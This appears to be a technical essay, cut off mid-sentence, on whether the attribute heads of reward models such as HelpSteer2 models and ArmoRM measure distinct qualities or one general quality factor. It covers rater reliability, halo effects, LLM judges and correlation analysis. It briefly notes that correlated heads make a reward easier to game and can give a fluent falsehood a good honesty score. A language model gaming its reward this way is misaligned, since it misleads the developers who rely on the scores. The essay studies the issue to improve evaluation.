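# Whether the attribute scores of a reward model reduce to one general quality factor

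## Multi-attribute reward models and what it would mean for their scores to be one factor

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. Its main use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate responses, the reward model learns to predict their judgements, and a language model is then trained further to write responses that score highly. The reward model replaces the human judges during this training because people could not read everything the language model writes. Developers also use the scores to filter responses, drawing several for one prompt and keeping the one with the highest score.

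Most reward models return a single score. Some score several attributes of a response, such as helpfulness, correctness, honesty, safety and verbosity (how long or wordy the response is for what the prompt asked), and then combine these scores into one number. A developer who sees the separate scores can in principle tell why a response did well and change how much each attribute counts. That works only if the scores measure different things, and they may instead mostly reflect one overall judgement of quality.

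### Training on choices and training on ratings

For preference data, an annotator sees two responses to a prompt $x$ and picks one. Call the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected one $y_r$. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for paired comparisons, converts the gap between two scores into the probability that people prefer $y_c$:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

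The Bradley–Terry loss, which training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$L_{BT} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Two responses with equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the chosen response leads by two points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13.

The loss depends only on the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would leave it unchanged. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) conclude in *HelpSteer2* that a response scoring 4 on one prompt need not be better than a response scoring 2 on another. Correlations between such scores and other variables should therefore be computed within prompts, where the constant cancels.

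Preference labels also don't record how much better one response is than the other. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, point out that a pair of responses rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. Some preference labels are themselves summaries of attribute ratings. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, describes datasets whose makers rate each response on several attributes, aggregate the ratings and mark the response with the higher total as preferred.

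The alternative is to train on the ratings themselves. Each response comes with a vector $\mathbf{r}$ of $k$ ratings, one per attribute. A backbone $f_\theta$, which is a language model without its output layer, turns the prompt and response into a feature vector, and a matrix $W$ with one column per attribute turns the features into $k$ scores:

$$\min_{\theta, W} \; \mathbb{E}\, \big\| W^\top f_\theta(x,y) - \mathbf{r} \big\|_2^2 = \min_{\theta, W} \; \mathbb{E} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big( w_i^\top f_\theta(x,y) - r_i \big)^2$$

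Each column $w_i$ is an attribute head. The loss on the right-hand side is a sum over attributes, so each head affects only its own attribute's error, and no term depends on whether the heads differ. If raters always gave two attributes the same rating, identical heads would fit them best.

### HelpSteer2 models and ArmoRM

Wang, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA built the HelpSteer2 dataset from 10,681 prompts with two responses each. At least three annotators rated every response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The reward models compute five scores by applying one linear layer to the features of the token that ends the response. The researchers started from base language models (Llama 3 70B and their own Nemotron-4 340B) and trained the backbone and heads together on the ratings. To get a single number, they used a fixed "goodness" score, 0.65 ×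 helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, with the weights that best separated good from bad responses on a public benchmark. The score gives no weight to complexity or verbosity.

ArmoRM, from Wang, Xiong and colleagues, has 19 heads trained on eight datasets. Five heads come from the original HelpSteer, five from UltraFeedback (including one for honesty), five from a dataset of code ratings, one for safety from BeaverTails, and three from collections with a single score each. Some heads are overall judgements by name, such as UltraFeedback's "overall score" and another collection's "overall quality". The researchers rescaled every rating to between 0 and 1 and fitted the heads by ordinary linear regression on a CPU. They then trained a small gating network that weights the heads according to the prompt.

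That fit took little compute because the backbone was frozen. The backbone came from a Llama-3 8B reward model that four of ArmoRM's five authors, with other colleagues, had already trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. This order bears on whether the scores are one factor. In a Bradley–Terry model the score is a single linear function of the features, $r = w_S^\top f$, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the features always lies along $w_S$. Every training pair pushes the features of the chosen response one way along that line and those of the rejected response the other way. The backbone has learned to spread responses out from worse to better before a head is fitted to attributes such as honesty, and a linear head on frozen features can use only what those features already contain.

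A strong common factor in ArmoRM's scores could come from the ratings, the backbone's earlier training, or both. A HelpSteer2 model has no earlier preference training, so the ratings are the most likely source. Because ArmoRM's backbone is frozen, each of its 19 heads is a separate regression, and deleting one would not change the others. The five HelpSteer2 heads do affect each other, through the features they jointly shape.

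Preference training may not remove everything else. On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, ArmoRM reached 89.0 and the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its backbone reached 83.6. Both models used the same features, so those features held usable information that the single preference score had missed. That information may not be about 19 separate attributes, though, because ArmoRM's gating network was also trained on ten preference datasets of its own.

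Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, hypothesise that a model trained only on chosen and rejected labels cannot distinguish fine differences in quality. They trained a preference head and attribute heads together on one backbone. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral backbone and the HelpSteer2 ratings, the average of the attribute heads scored 79.9 on RewardBench, against 66.0 for heads trained on ratings alone. Preference training evidently reaches the attribute heads through the shared features. But RewardBench counts only correct choices, so the gain could mean either that each head became better at its own attribute or that all of them drifted towards overall preference.

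### The general factor, from school marks to reward scores

The idea that one hidden quantity could explain many correlated scores comes from psychology. *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (Spearman, 1904) compared boys' marks in Classics, French, English and Mathematics with their musical talent and their ability to tell nearly identical tones apart. Every correlation was positive, from 0.83 between Classics and French down to 0.40 between music and tone discrimination. Spearman concluded that all such abilities share a "common fundamental Function" to varying degrees, and that each also has a specific part.

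For the scores of a reward model the same idea reads:

$$s_i = \lambda_i \, g + e_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on attribute $i$, and $g$ is the general quality factor, which has one value per response. The loading $\lambda_i$ is how strongly $s_i$ depends on $g$, and $e_i$ is the specific part, which is uncorrelated with $g$ and with the other specific parts. If all the scores and $g$ have variance 1, the correlation between two attributes is the product of their loadings, $\lambda_i \lambda_j$, and $\lambda_i^2$ is the share of attribute $i$'s variance that comes from $g$.

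The one-factor model makes a testable prediction. If each correlation is the product of the loadings of the two scores, then the ratio of one score's correlation with a third score to another's must be the same whichever third score is used. In Spearman's table, the ratio of the Classics correlation to the Mathematics correlation is nearly constant for French (1.24), English (1.22) and music (1.24), but it is 1.47 for tone discrimination.

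Scores can share a general factor and still have parts specific to each of them. After correcting for measurement error, Spearman put the ratio of common to specific factor at 99 to 1 for Classics, 49 to 51 for music and 19 to 81 for judging weights. Suppose every attribute score of a reward model had a loading of 0.7 on a single general factor. All the correlations between scores would be 0.49 and the general factor would be easy to find, but 51 percent of each score's variance would still be specific to that score. The scores reduce to one factor only if these specific parts are negligible or are noise.

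People's judgements of AI systems seem to share a common factor that does not fully explain them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared the attributes people say they care about with the AI models they rate highly. Its seven attribute profiles, which record how strong each AI model seemed to other participants on each attribute, correlated strongly with one another, and their average was reproducible across halves of the raters (correlation 0.69). With that average removed, the remainder of each profile still helped to predict which models a person would favour given that person's priorities (coefficient 0.29, standard error 0.08). These are perceptions of whole models, so the result does not extend to single responses or to a reward model's heads, but it does show that strongly correlated attributes can each contain usable information.

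Spearman's inference also met an objection from the psychologist Godfrey Thomson, who held that the same pattern of correlations would appear without a common factor if each test drew on many small things, such as inherited traits, scraps of knowledge and habits. *A Gaggle of Gs* (Tredoux, 2025) recounts the dispute. In a reward model, fluency, layout, length, confident tone and accurate detail could easily each feed into several heads, and that overlap alone would make the scores rise and fall together. So even if a single number summarises the scores well, their correlations cannot show that the model contains a single quality factor.

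### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"The attributes are really one" can mean any of four things, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | What it is about | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The ratings correlate | The labels from human annotators or a judge model | Correlate the ratings in the training data |
| The output scores correlate | The heads' scores on some set of responses | Score new responses, correlate the heads, extract a general factor and check how much of it is response length |
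| The attributes share one direction | The features inside the model | Find the direction for each attribute and see whether changing one moves the others |
| One score predicts choices as well as several | People's preferences between responses | Compare a single score with the combined scores on pairs that neither trained on |

Take a model that has just two features, one for whether an answer is correct and one for whether it is candid about what it does not know. Suppose its training responses came from strong and weak language models, where the strong ones were usually both and the weak ones usually neither, so that the two ratings correlate at 0.9. The correctness head could be $(1, 0)$ and the honesty head $(0, 1)$. These directions are perpendicular, and yet on those responses the two scores also correlate at 0.9, because the features do. In general

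$$\mathrm{corr}(s_i, s_j) = \frac{w_i^\top \Sigma\, w_j}{\sqrt{w_i^\top \Sigma\, w_i}\,\sqrt{w_j^\top \Sigma\, w_j}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features over the responses someone happened to score. Now give the model a wrong answer that openly admits its uncertainty. The two scores separate at once. A different model, in which both heads were $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, would have looked almost the same on the training responses and would give the candid wrong answer one middling score twice. The ratings correlate equally in both cases, and only the second model has a single direction for the two attributes.

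Two attributes whose ratings correlate only modestly may still reflect a single judgement, because a lot of rater error can lower the correlation. Spearman had a man and a woman shoot at the same sequence of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at only 0.52 because both were inaccurate shots. When he corrected for how poorly each shooter's rounds agreed with one another, the correlation rose to 1.00.

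The claim about prediction is looser still, because it can hold even when a model's attributes are perfectly distinct. Any fixed weighted sum of linear heads is a linear head. A single head with weights $0.65\,w_{\text{help}} + 0.8\,w_{\text{corr}} + 0.45\,w_{\text{coh}}$ would give the same goodness score as a HelpSteer2 model and so rank every pair of responses identically. Several scores can outperform one only if the weighting changes with the prompt or the user, or if training on several attributes has given the backbone better features.

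### Why a repeated score is a problem

Wang, Xiong and colleagues call ArmoRM's dimensions "human-interpretable" and give honesty, verbosity and safety as examples. They imagine a user who finds that 40 percent of a response's score came from helpfulness and 60 percent from length, and who then shifts all the weight to helpfulness. If the honesty head's scores mostly track helpfulness, shifting weight from helpfulness to honesty would change almost nothing, and a fluent falsehood that looks useful would get a good honesty score.

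Checking an honesty head against honesty ratings will not show whether it tracks only general quality. A head that did would still agree fairly well with the ratings, as long as honest responses in the test set were usually the better ones. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) makes the same point about language models that act as judges. Even when a judge's scores for one quality correlate best with human scores for that quality, the judge may not be assessing it independently of the others.

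Repetition among the scores would also weaken an argument for training language models on several attributes. Zhang and colleagues reason that a reward that depends on many qualities is harder to game, since the language model has to improve on all of them. That holds only if the qualities can vary separately, because otherwise a trick that raises one score raises them all. In their experiments, the preference head did about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute heads. They think this suggests that joint training had already built the attribute information into the shared features, but attribute scores that merely duplicated the preference score would have produced the same result.

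## How closely the attributes move together in the training ratings

An attribute head learns to reproduce the ratings that people or a language model gave for its attribute. If the ratings for two attributes are correlated across the training responses, heads that fit them well will produce correlated scores. A test for a general quality factor in a reward model therefore starts with its training ratings, which anyone can examine without running the model.

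### The two HelpSteer datasets

The first of the two datasets, *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), contains ratings of 37,120 responses, all written by one NVIDIA model with 43 billion parameters. About 200 annotators in the United States rated them after a training course and a test on 35 sample responses. A single annotator scored each response from 0 to 4 on all five attributes, independently of the other responses to the same prompt. Correctness meant including all the pertinent facts without errors, coherence meant consistent and clear expression, complexity meant intellectual depth, and verbosity meant the amount of detail. Helpfulness and correctness overlap by definition, since an answer that leaves out a pertinent fact is less correct and usually less helpful.

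HelpSteer2 has fewer responses (21,362) and more raters. NVIDIA's contractor, Scale AI, used about 1,000 annotators. At least three of them scored each response, and each annotator rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other. The responses also varied more, coming from NVIDIA models of 8 to 340 billion parameters, a Mistral model and, in 5.9 percent of cases, human writers.

Both papers report how closely each attribute's ratings follow the helpfulness ratings:

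| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

In HelpSteer2, the ratings for correctness and helpfulness, the two attributes that matter most to a user, are so strongly correlated that they nearly duplicate each other. Complexity and verbosity are only weakly correlated with helpfulness, so the five attributes do not all reflect a single judgement of quality.

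Wang and colleagues attribute the changes between the datasets to better responses. Average coherence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 4, and a rating that is nearly always high varies too little to correlate strongly with the others. They argue that because almost every response is coherent, perceived helpfulness depends more on factual accuracy. They take the lower correlations for complexity and verbosity as a sign that annotators were less influenced by either.

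Other differences between the datasets could have contributed. Averaging several annotators' ratings removes some of their random error, which raises a correlation even if nothing else changes. Helpfulness ratings also varied more in HelpSteer2 (a standard deviation of 1.27 against 0.98), as expected when responses come from both strong and weak models. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness might have fallen because extra detail means something different in longer responses, rather than because of the annotators. HelpSteer responses averaged 497 characters, so more detail probably helped. HelpSteer2 responses averaged 1,493, and if some were too short and others too long, helpfulness would rise and then fall with verbosity, giving a correlation near zero.

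These figures cover only the pairs that include helpfulness. One more published number narrows down some of the others. In HelpSteer the four remaining attributes together explained 73.0 percent of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness explains $0.8525^2$, or 72.7 percent, by itself, so coherence, complexity and verbosity added about 0.3 percentage points between them. For two predictors, the share of variance explained is

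$$R^2 = r_{hc}^2 + \frac{(r_{hk} - r_{hc}\, r_{ck})^2}{1 - r_{ck}^2}$$

where $h$ is helpfulness, $c$ is correctness and $k$ is a second attribute. This share cannot exceed the 73.0 percent that all four predictors reach, and that limits $r_{ck}$, the correlation between correctness and the second attribute. For coherence it must lie between about 0.69 and 0.79. For complexity the range is 0.21 to 0.34, and for verbosity 0.23 to 0.37. Coherence therefore followed correctness more closely than it followed helpfulness (0.63), and it said almost nothing about helpfulness that correctness had not already said.

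The calculation puts no useful limit on the correlation between complexity and verbosity. Both datasets are public, so a developer can compute all ten correlations. The HelpSteer2 correlations are worth computing twice, once across all responses and once on the differences between the two responses to each prompt. A hard prompt tends to lower several ratings for both responses, and taking differences removes that effect.

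### Correcting for disagreement between annotators

Annotators disagree, and their random errors make two attributes look less related than they are, as they did for Spearman's two poor shots. His correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, where a reliability is the share of a rating's variance that is not random error:

$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{R_h R_k}}$$

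Wang and colleagues report agreement between annotators as a quadratic weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Treated as the reliability $R_1$ of one annotator, the kappa gives the reliability of an average of $n$ annotators through the Spearman–Brown formula:

$$R_n = \frac{n R_1}{1 + (n-1) R_1}$$

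For helpfulness, with three annotators, this is $3 \times 0.791 / (1 + 2 \times 0.791) = 0.919$. The same formula gives the values for the other attributes.

| Attribute | Reliability of one annotator | Reliability of three | Observed correlation with helpfulness | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.791 | 0.919 | | |
| Correctness | 0.793 | 0.920 | 0.943 | 1.03 |
| Coherence | 0.428 | 0.692 | 0.498 | 0.62 |
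| Complexity | 0.427 | 0.691 | 0.181 | 0.23 |
| Verbosity | 0.548 | 0.784 | 0.060 | 0.07 |

Correcting for annotator noise raises coherence's correlation with helpfulness the most, because annotators agreed poorly about coherence. Complexity and verbosity still correlate only weakly with helpfulness after the correction, so noise does not explain their low correlations.

A true correlation cannot be 1.03, so for correctness at least one assumption has failed. The formula assumes that an annotator's error on one attribute is unrelated to the same annotator's error on the other. In HelpSteer2 the same people scored both. An annotator who overlooks a false claim will probably rate the response too high on correctness and on helpfulness, and such paired errors add to the correlation. A fuller version of the formula includes them:

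$$r = \rho_T \sqrt{R_h R_k} + \rho_E \sqrt{(1-R_h)(1-R_k)}$$

Here $\rho_T$ is the correlation between the ratings that a very large group of annotators would agree on, and $\rho_E$ is the correlation between the errors. For helpfulness and correctness this becomes $0.943 = 0.920\,\rho_T + 0.081\,\rho_E$. Neither correlation can exceed 1, so $\rho_E$ must be at least 0.29 and $\rho_T$ at least 0.94. Correlated errors alone cannot have made two clearly different attributes look alike, because ratings from three annotators contain too little error. They matter more for coherence, where $\rho_T$ could be from 0.43, if the errors are perfectly correlated, to 0.62, if they are uncorrelated.

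The same equation shows that the rise in correlation from 0.85 in HelpSteer to 0.94 in HelpSteer2 could come entirely from averaging three annotators instead of using one, with no change in how much factual accuracy counted. If the agreed ratings for helpfulness and correctness were identical ($\rho_T = 1$) and the errors correlated at 0.29, one HelpSteer2 annotator's ratings of the two attributes would correlate at 0.85, the same as in HelpSteer. This assumes that the HelpSteer annotators were about as reliable as those for HelpSteer2, which we can't check from the HelpSteer ratings because each response had only one annotator.

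Understated reliability would also push the corrected value above 1. Single-annotator reliability would have to be about 0.85, rather than 0.79, to bring it down to exactly 1. The reliability is unlikely to be understated, because the dataset was filtered for agreement, which makes annotators look more reliable than new ones would be. Wang and colleagues collected up to five ratings per response and kept the three that agreed most. The contractor removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and the researchers then dropped about 10 percent of the samples because the helpfulness ratings were more than two points apart. Together these steps removed about half of all annotations. Before the last step, the kappas were 0.706 for helpfulness and 0.715 for correctness, which give a corrected correlation of 1.07.

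The calculation also assumes that the published correlations use the average of three ratings per response. If they use single ratings, the correction gives 1.19, which would take even more paired error to explain. And it assumes that annotators make independent mistakes. When a confident but wrong answer impresses all three in the same way, the formula treats their shared mistake as part of the true rating. The corrected figures therefore measure what annotators agree on, which can include shared biases.

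### Halo, and why a high correlation does not prove it

Halo occurs when a rater's overall impression influences their ratings of separate attributes, making the ratings correlate more strongly than the attributes themselves do. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920. An annotator who likes an answer may give it a 4 for coherence without considering its coherence.

A high correlation alone does not prove a halo effect. Stronger language models write responses that are both more accurate and more coherent, so a careful annotator without this bias would still give correlated ratings to responses from a mix of stronger and weaker models. It is hard to work out how much of the correlation comes from the responses themselves.

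*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports a pre-registered audit of twelve language models as judges of 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school examination. Each model scored the essays three times on the examination's five competencies. A judge's scores for different competencies correlated at between 0.48 and 0.79. Sunkavalli then fitted a statistical model that estimates the quality of each essay, the severity of each judge and the difficulty of each competency. The residual is the part of a score beyond these estimates. If a judge's residuals for different competencies still correlate, the judge has been scoring the essay as a whole in a way that the essay's estimated quality does not explain.

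The average residual correlation was 0.26, and individual judges ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Sunkavalli calculated the same statistic for trained human raters of two sets of English essays, and found between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other. On average, the language models had as much halo as the human raters of the second set and more than those of the first.

Sunkavalli now treats that comparison as superseded because it compared Portuguese competencies with English traits. In a later check, the language models scored the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and the same calculation was applied to both groups. The median judge had a residual correlation of 0.19 on the first set of essays, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters, and 0.37 on the second set, against 0.53 and 0.59. No judge showed more halo than the human rater with the higher correlation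 on either set. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved because this check was not pre-registered and came after the first result was known.

The human raters' figures for residual halo rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59 between the two calculations, although their scores had not changed. Residual halo depends heavily on which raters and essays are included, so a figure from one study is a poor guide to another, and none of these figures comes from ratings of chat responses. The method would also be hard to apply to HelpSteer2 because it has to estimate how severe each rater is, and HelpSteer2's 1,000 annotators seldom rated the same responses. Like the reliability correction, the method also counts anything all the judges have in common as quality.

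### Ratings that language models give

Much of ArmoRM's training data comes from language models rather than human annotators. For example, GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback, the dataset used to train ArmoRM's honesty head. If GPT-4's honesty ratings also reflect other attributes, the head learns to predict that mixture.

There is evidence that models of that generation did mix them up. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) examined GPT-3.5's scores for the fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency of a standard set of news summaries. Most correlations between its scores for these qualities were significantly higher than those between human experts' scores. Sometimes its score for one quality matched the experts' score for a different quality better than their score for the same one. GPT-4 matched the experts better overall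 (an average correlation of 0.63 against 0.52), but its scores for different qualities were even more closely correlated with each other.

Hu and colleagues followed this with an experiment, which is better evidence than a correlation because it changes one thing at a time. They damaged each of 1,000 good texts in 18 ways, each meant to affect particular qualities, and 40 human annotators checked on a sample which qualities each kind of damage should affect. They then compared GPT-3.5's scores, on a scale with a maximum of 5, before and after the damage. Making a text contradict its source lowered the score for non-contradiction by 3.68 points, as expected, but it also lowered grammaticality by 2.78 points and simplicity by 2.54, although the change had nothing to do with either. Spelling mistakes lowered grammaticality by 3.65 points and coherence by 1.16.

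GPT-3.5 could rate the attributes separately when the fault was subtle, but not when the text contained an obvious error. For example, adding a sentence that the source did not support lowered the non-hallucination score by 1.01 points and changed the fluency score by only 0.03. A reward model trained on such ratings might therefore have heads that distinguish the attributes well on most responses but move together on the bad ones.

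*DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied comments that language models wrote on students' computer science assignments. Three researchers scored 200 of these comments on 16 qualities, such as specificity, encouraging tone and factual error, and several of the qualities correlated positively. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 100 of the human-scored examples, scored 2,000 comments on the same qualities, and most of the correlations between its scores were close to zero. Qian and colleagues think the humans judged each comment as a whole, while the language model applied the rubric item by item.

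Other features of the study could also explain the low correlations. Nearly all the comments scored close to the maximum for content, with each model's comments averaging between 91 and 99 out of 100, and scores that hardly vary tend to correlate weakly. The two sets of comments also differed. On content quality, the fine-tuned model agreed only modestly with the human scores (a kappa of 0.32), and noise in scores weakens their correlations. Low correlations can occur because a judge distinguishes the qualities well or because it measures them badly, and the correlations alone cannot show which. Training on human-scored examples may matter too, since GPT-4.1 had been trained on scores for this exact rubric, while Hu and colleagues only described each quality in a prompt.

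### Scoring one attribute at a time

A common recommendation is to ask the judge about each attribute separately, so that its score for one cannot influence the next. Sunkavalli tested this on six of the cheaper judges. Scoring each competency in a separate request lowered the residual halo for five of the six and roughly halved the median, from 0.31 to 0.16. Some of the overlap between scores evidently came from writing them all in one reply.

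Requesting each score separately does not entirely remove the convergence. Hu and colleagues had models rate one quality of one text at a time, and the scores for different qualities still converged. Longer definitions of a quality made the scores somewhat less alike. Telling the model to consider only the stated quality brought slight and unstable gains, and the convergence persisted even when the researchers gave no definition. They conclude that the models are sensitive to grammatical errors and contradictions by default.

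Scoring attributes separately may not make the ratings more accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three current language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with smaller classifiers on human-labelled data that included a sample of HelpSteer2. Scoring one criterion at a time instead of a whole rubric changed some of the numbers but none of the main conclusions. The format also made little difference when models rated their own answers. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models to rate their effort, ability, confidence and four other qualities, and the ratings were stable whether the questions were asked separately or together.

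Rao and Callison-Burch's HelpSteer2 results point to a different problem with machine ratings. The three language models and one classifier had an average kappa of 0.66 with one another, but only 0.31 with the human labels. The language models gave exactly the human rating between 39 and 55 percent of the time. Always giving the same rating, whatever the response, would have matched 60 percent of the time. Part of the gap may come from different uses of the scale, since the judges followed a rubric written by the researchers and the human annotators followed HelpSteer2's own guidelines. Still, four judges that agree this well would look highly reliable in the calculation used above for human annotators, even though most of what they agree on differs from what the human annotators thought. Having a second language model rate a machine-rated dataset again will not expose errors that the two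 models share.

### What remains after general quality is removed

As the first section noted, people's perceptions of AI models share a common factor, but each attribute also keeps something specific to it. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* obtained this result in a way that affects what the result can show about ratings.

The data come from PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first rated from 0 to 100 how important various attributes of an AI's responses were to them, then held about six conversations each. At the start of each conversation, up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the same prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. After the conversation, the participant scored the best-rated answer on seven of the attributes: factuality, helpfulness, fluency, creativity, safety, diversity of viewpoints, and fit with the participant's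 values.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* averages those scores by model, which gives each model a profile of seven perceived strengths. For each participant, the researchers used profiles built only from other people's scores, after subtracting the part of each person's scores that the person's own priorities would predict. Participants who cared relatively more about an attribute gave relatively higher ratings to models that others saw as strong on it, with an average coefficient of 0.93. When the researchers matched each priority with the profile for a different attribute, the average coefficient over six such mismatches was −0.06, and the largest was 0.28. If the profiles had contained only general quality, the mismatched pairings should have predicted ratings about as well as the correct ones.

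Removing the seven-attribute average from each profile reduced the coefficient to 0.29 (standard error 0.08), still more than three standard errors from zero. The profiles describe whole models rather than single responses, and they rest only on answers that participants had already picked as the best, which encourages a halo effect. When the researchers instead measured attributes in the text of each response, using proxies such as the share of numbers and capitalised words for factuality, people's priorities did not reliably predict what they rewarded (0.09, standard error 0.08).

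Those proxies were poor substitutes for what people perceive, but the features that did track perception suggest how ratings can correlate without one overall judgement. Participants saw longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints. They saw answers with lists and headings as more helpful and more creative, and answers containing refusals or disclaimers as less of both. The associations were small, with standardised coefficients between 0.05 and 0.09 in absolute value. But if one visible feature shifts several perceived attributes, their ratings will correlate, as Thomson argued for mental tests, and a reward model trained on those ratings can learn the feature instead of the attributes.

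## Measuring the correlations among a model's scores and extracting a general factor

The training ratings show only what a reward model's heads could have learned. To find out how the heads actually score responses, a developer runs the model on a fresh set of responses, correlates the heads' scores and checks how much of their variation one general factor can explain. The result depends heavily on the developer's choices, starting with which responses to score.

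### Choosing responses and scoring them

The best source of responses is the language model that the reward model will later train or filter, because the correlation between two linear heads depends on how the features vary across the responses scored. Responses from the reward model's own training data are a poor choice because the heads were already fitted to their ratings. ArmoRM was trained on HelpSteer, for example, so HelpSteer2's validation prompts are a better choice for it. Each prompt should have at least four responses if possible, because the analysis compares responses to the same prompt and two responses allow only one comparison.

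Mixing responses from strong and weak language models inflates the correlations. Suppose two heads correlate at 0.2 among the responses of any one language model, and half the responses come from a stronger model that scores two standard deviations higher on both heads. The gap adds 1 to the covariance and 1 to each variance, so the correlation over all the responses is (0.2 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.6. Computing the correlation matrix separately for each language model avoids this. Benchmark pairs also inflate the correlations, because their makers choose one response to be better than the other.

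One pass through the reward model gives every head's score. A developer should correlate the raw scores, before any correction is applied. ArmoRM uses a matrix to correct for verbosity before it returns its single number, subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score from every other score. The multiples were chosen on UltraFeedback responses, so on different responses the correction can add a shared component that the raw scores did not have. The library *reward-lens* (2026) gives access to all 19 head vectors, but its default for ArmoRM is their average, which hides any differences between them.

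QRM, the model in Dorka's paper on quantile regression, outputs 19 quantiles for each of ArmoRM's 19 attributes, from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the likely rating. Quantiles of the same attribute are bound to rise and fall together, so a correlation matrix of all 361 outputs would mostly reflect those within-attribute correlations. Averaging each attribute's quantiles first avoids this by giving one score per attribute.

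Small mistakes in the input can change a reward model's scores a lot. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) found that leaving out the earlier turns of a conversation moved the score of the final response by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations in all seventeen models they tested. They checked their set-up by reproducing published benchmark results, and came within 1.2 points of ArmoRM's RewardBench score. Anyone computing a correlation matrix could start with the same check.

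### Subtracting each prompt's mean

Preference training leaves the level of each prompt's scores arbitrary, as the first section explained, but Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that scores from attribute heads also differ greatly between prompts. On HelpSteer2's validation set, 51 percent of the variance in ArmoRM's helpfulness scores lay between prompts, and the share ranged from 34 to 64 percent across the six reward models in their main comparison. The share was 81 percent for ArmoRM's combined score and about zero for human helpfulness ratings of the same responses.

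If two heads both score some prompts high and others low, they will correlate even when they disagree about which response to a prompt is better. Let $B_i$ be the share of head $i$'s variance that lies between prompts. The overall correlation is then

$$r_{ij} = \sqrt{B_i B_j}\;\rho^{\text{between}}_{ij} + \sqrt{(1-B_i)(1-B_j)}\;\rho^{\text{within}}_{ij}$$

Suppose differences between prompt means account for 0.51 of the variance in each of two heads' scores. If the heads' prompt means correlate at 0.9 and their scores for responses to the same prompt correlate at only 0.2, the overall correlation is 0.51 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.2 = 0.56. Most of this comes from differences between prompts rather than from how the heads judge responses. Subtracting each head's mean score for a prompt from its scores on that prompt leaves only the 0.2 correlation.

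Centring also removes real information, because some prompts do get better answers than others. A developer who filters data across many prompts needs to know which. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the top 30 percent of HelpSteer responses by score, then repeated the selection after subtracting the average score of separately generated responses to each prompt. The responses kept after the subtraction were less helpful for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on the 0-to-4 scale. The centred matrix therefore shows whether the heads distinguish between responses to the same prompt, which is the comparison that matters in reinforcement learning. A second matrix, computed on the prompt means, is useful for anyone who filters data by score.

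### Pearson or Spearman

The Pearson correlation measures how closely two scores follow a straight line. It suits factor analysis, which assumes that each score is a weighted sum of factors. The Spearman correlation uses only the rank order, so a few extreme responses affect it less. Obvious errors can lower every score at once, as they did for GPT-3.5 in the experiment with damaged texts, so a few responses with such errors could raise every Pearson correlation.

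A sensible approach is to use Pearson correlations for the main matrix and Spearman correlations as a check. If the Spearman values are much lower, a few bad responses may be producing the apparent general factor. A developer can test this by removing the lowest-scoring few percent of responses and recomputing the correlations. For ArmoRM, Wang and colleagues used Spearman correlation to set the verbosity correction.

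### Principal components and factor analysis

For $k$ heads, the result is a $k \times k$ matrix $R$ with ones on its diagonal. ArmoRM has 19 heads and therefore 171 different correlations, too many to judge by eye. Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of the standardised scores that has the most variance, then for the one with the most variance among those uncorrelated with it, and so on. The weights are the eigenvectors of $R$ and the variances are its eigenvalues:

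$$R\,v_m = \ell_m v_m, \qquad \ell_1 \ge \ell_2 \ge \dots \ge \ell_k, \qquad \sum_{m=1}^{k} \ell_m = k$$

The first component explains a share $\ell_1 / k$ of the total variance. That total includes the variance specific to each head, so part of the share comes from variance the heads do not have in common.

Factor analysis separates the two. It models the matrix as

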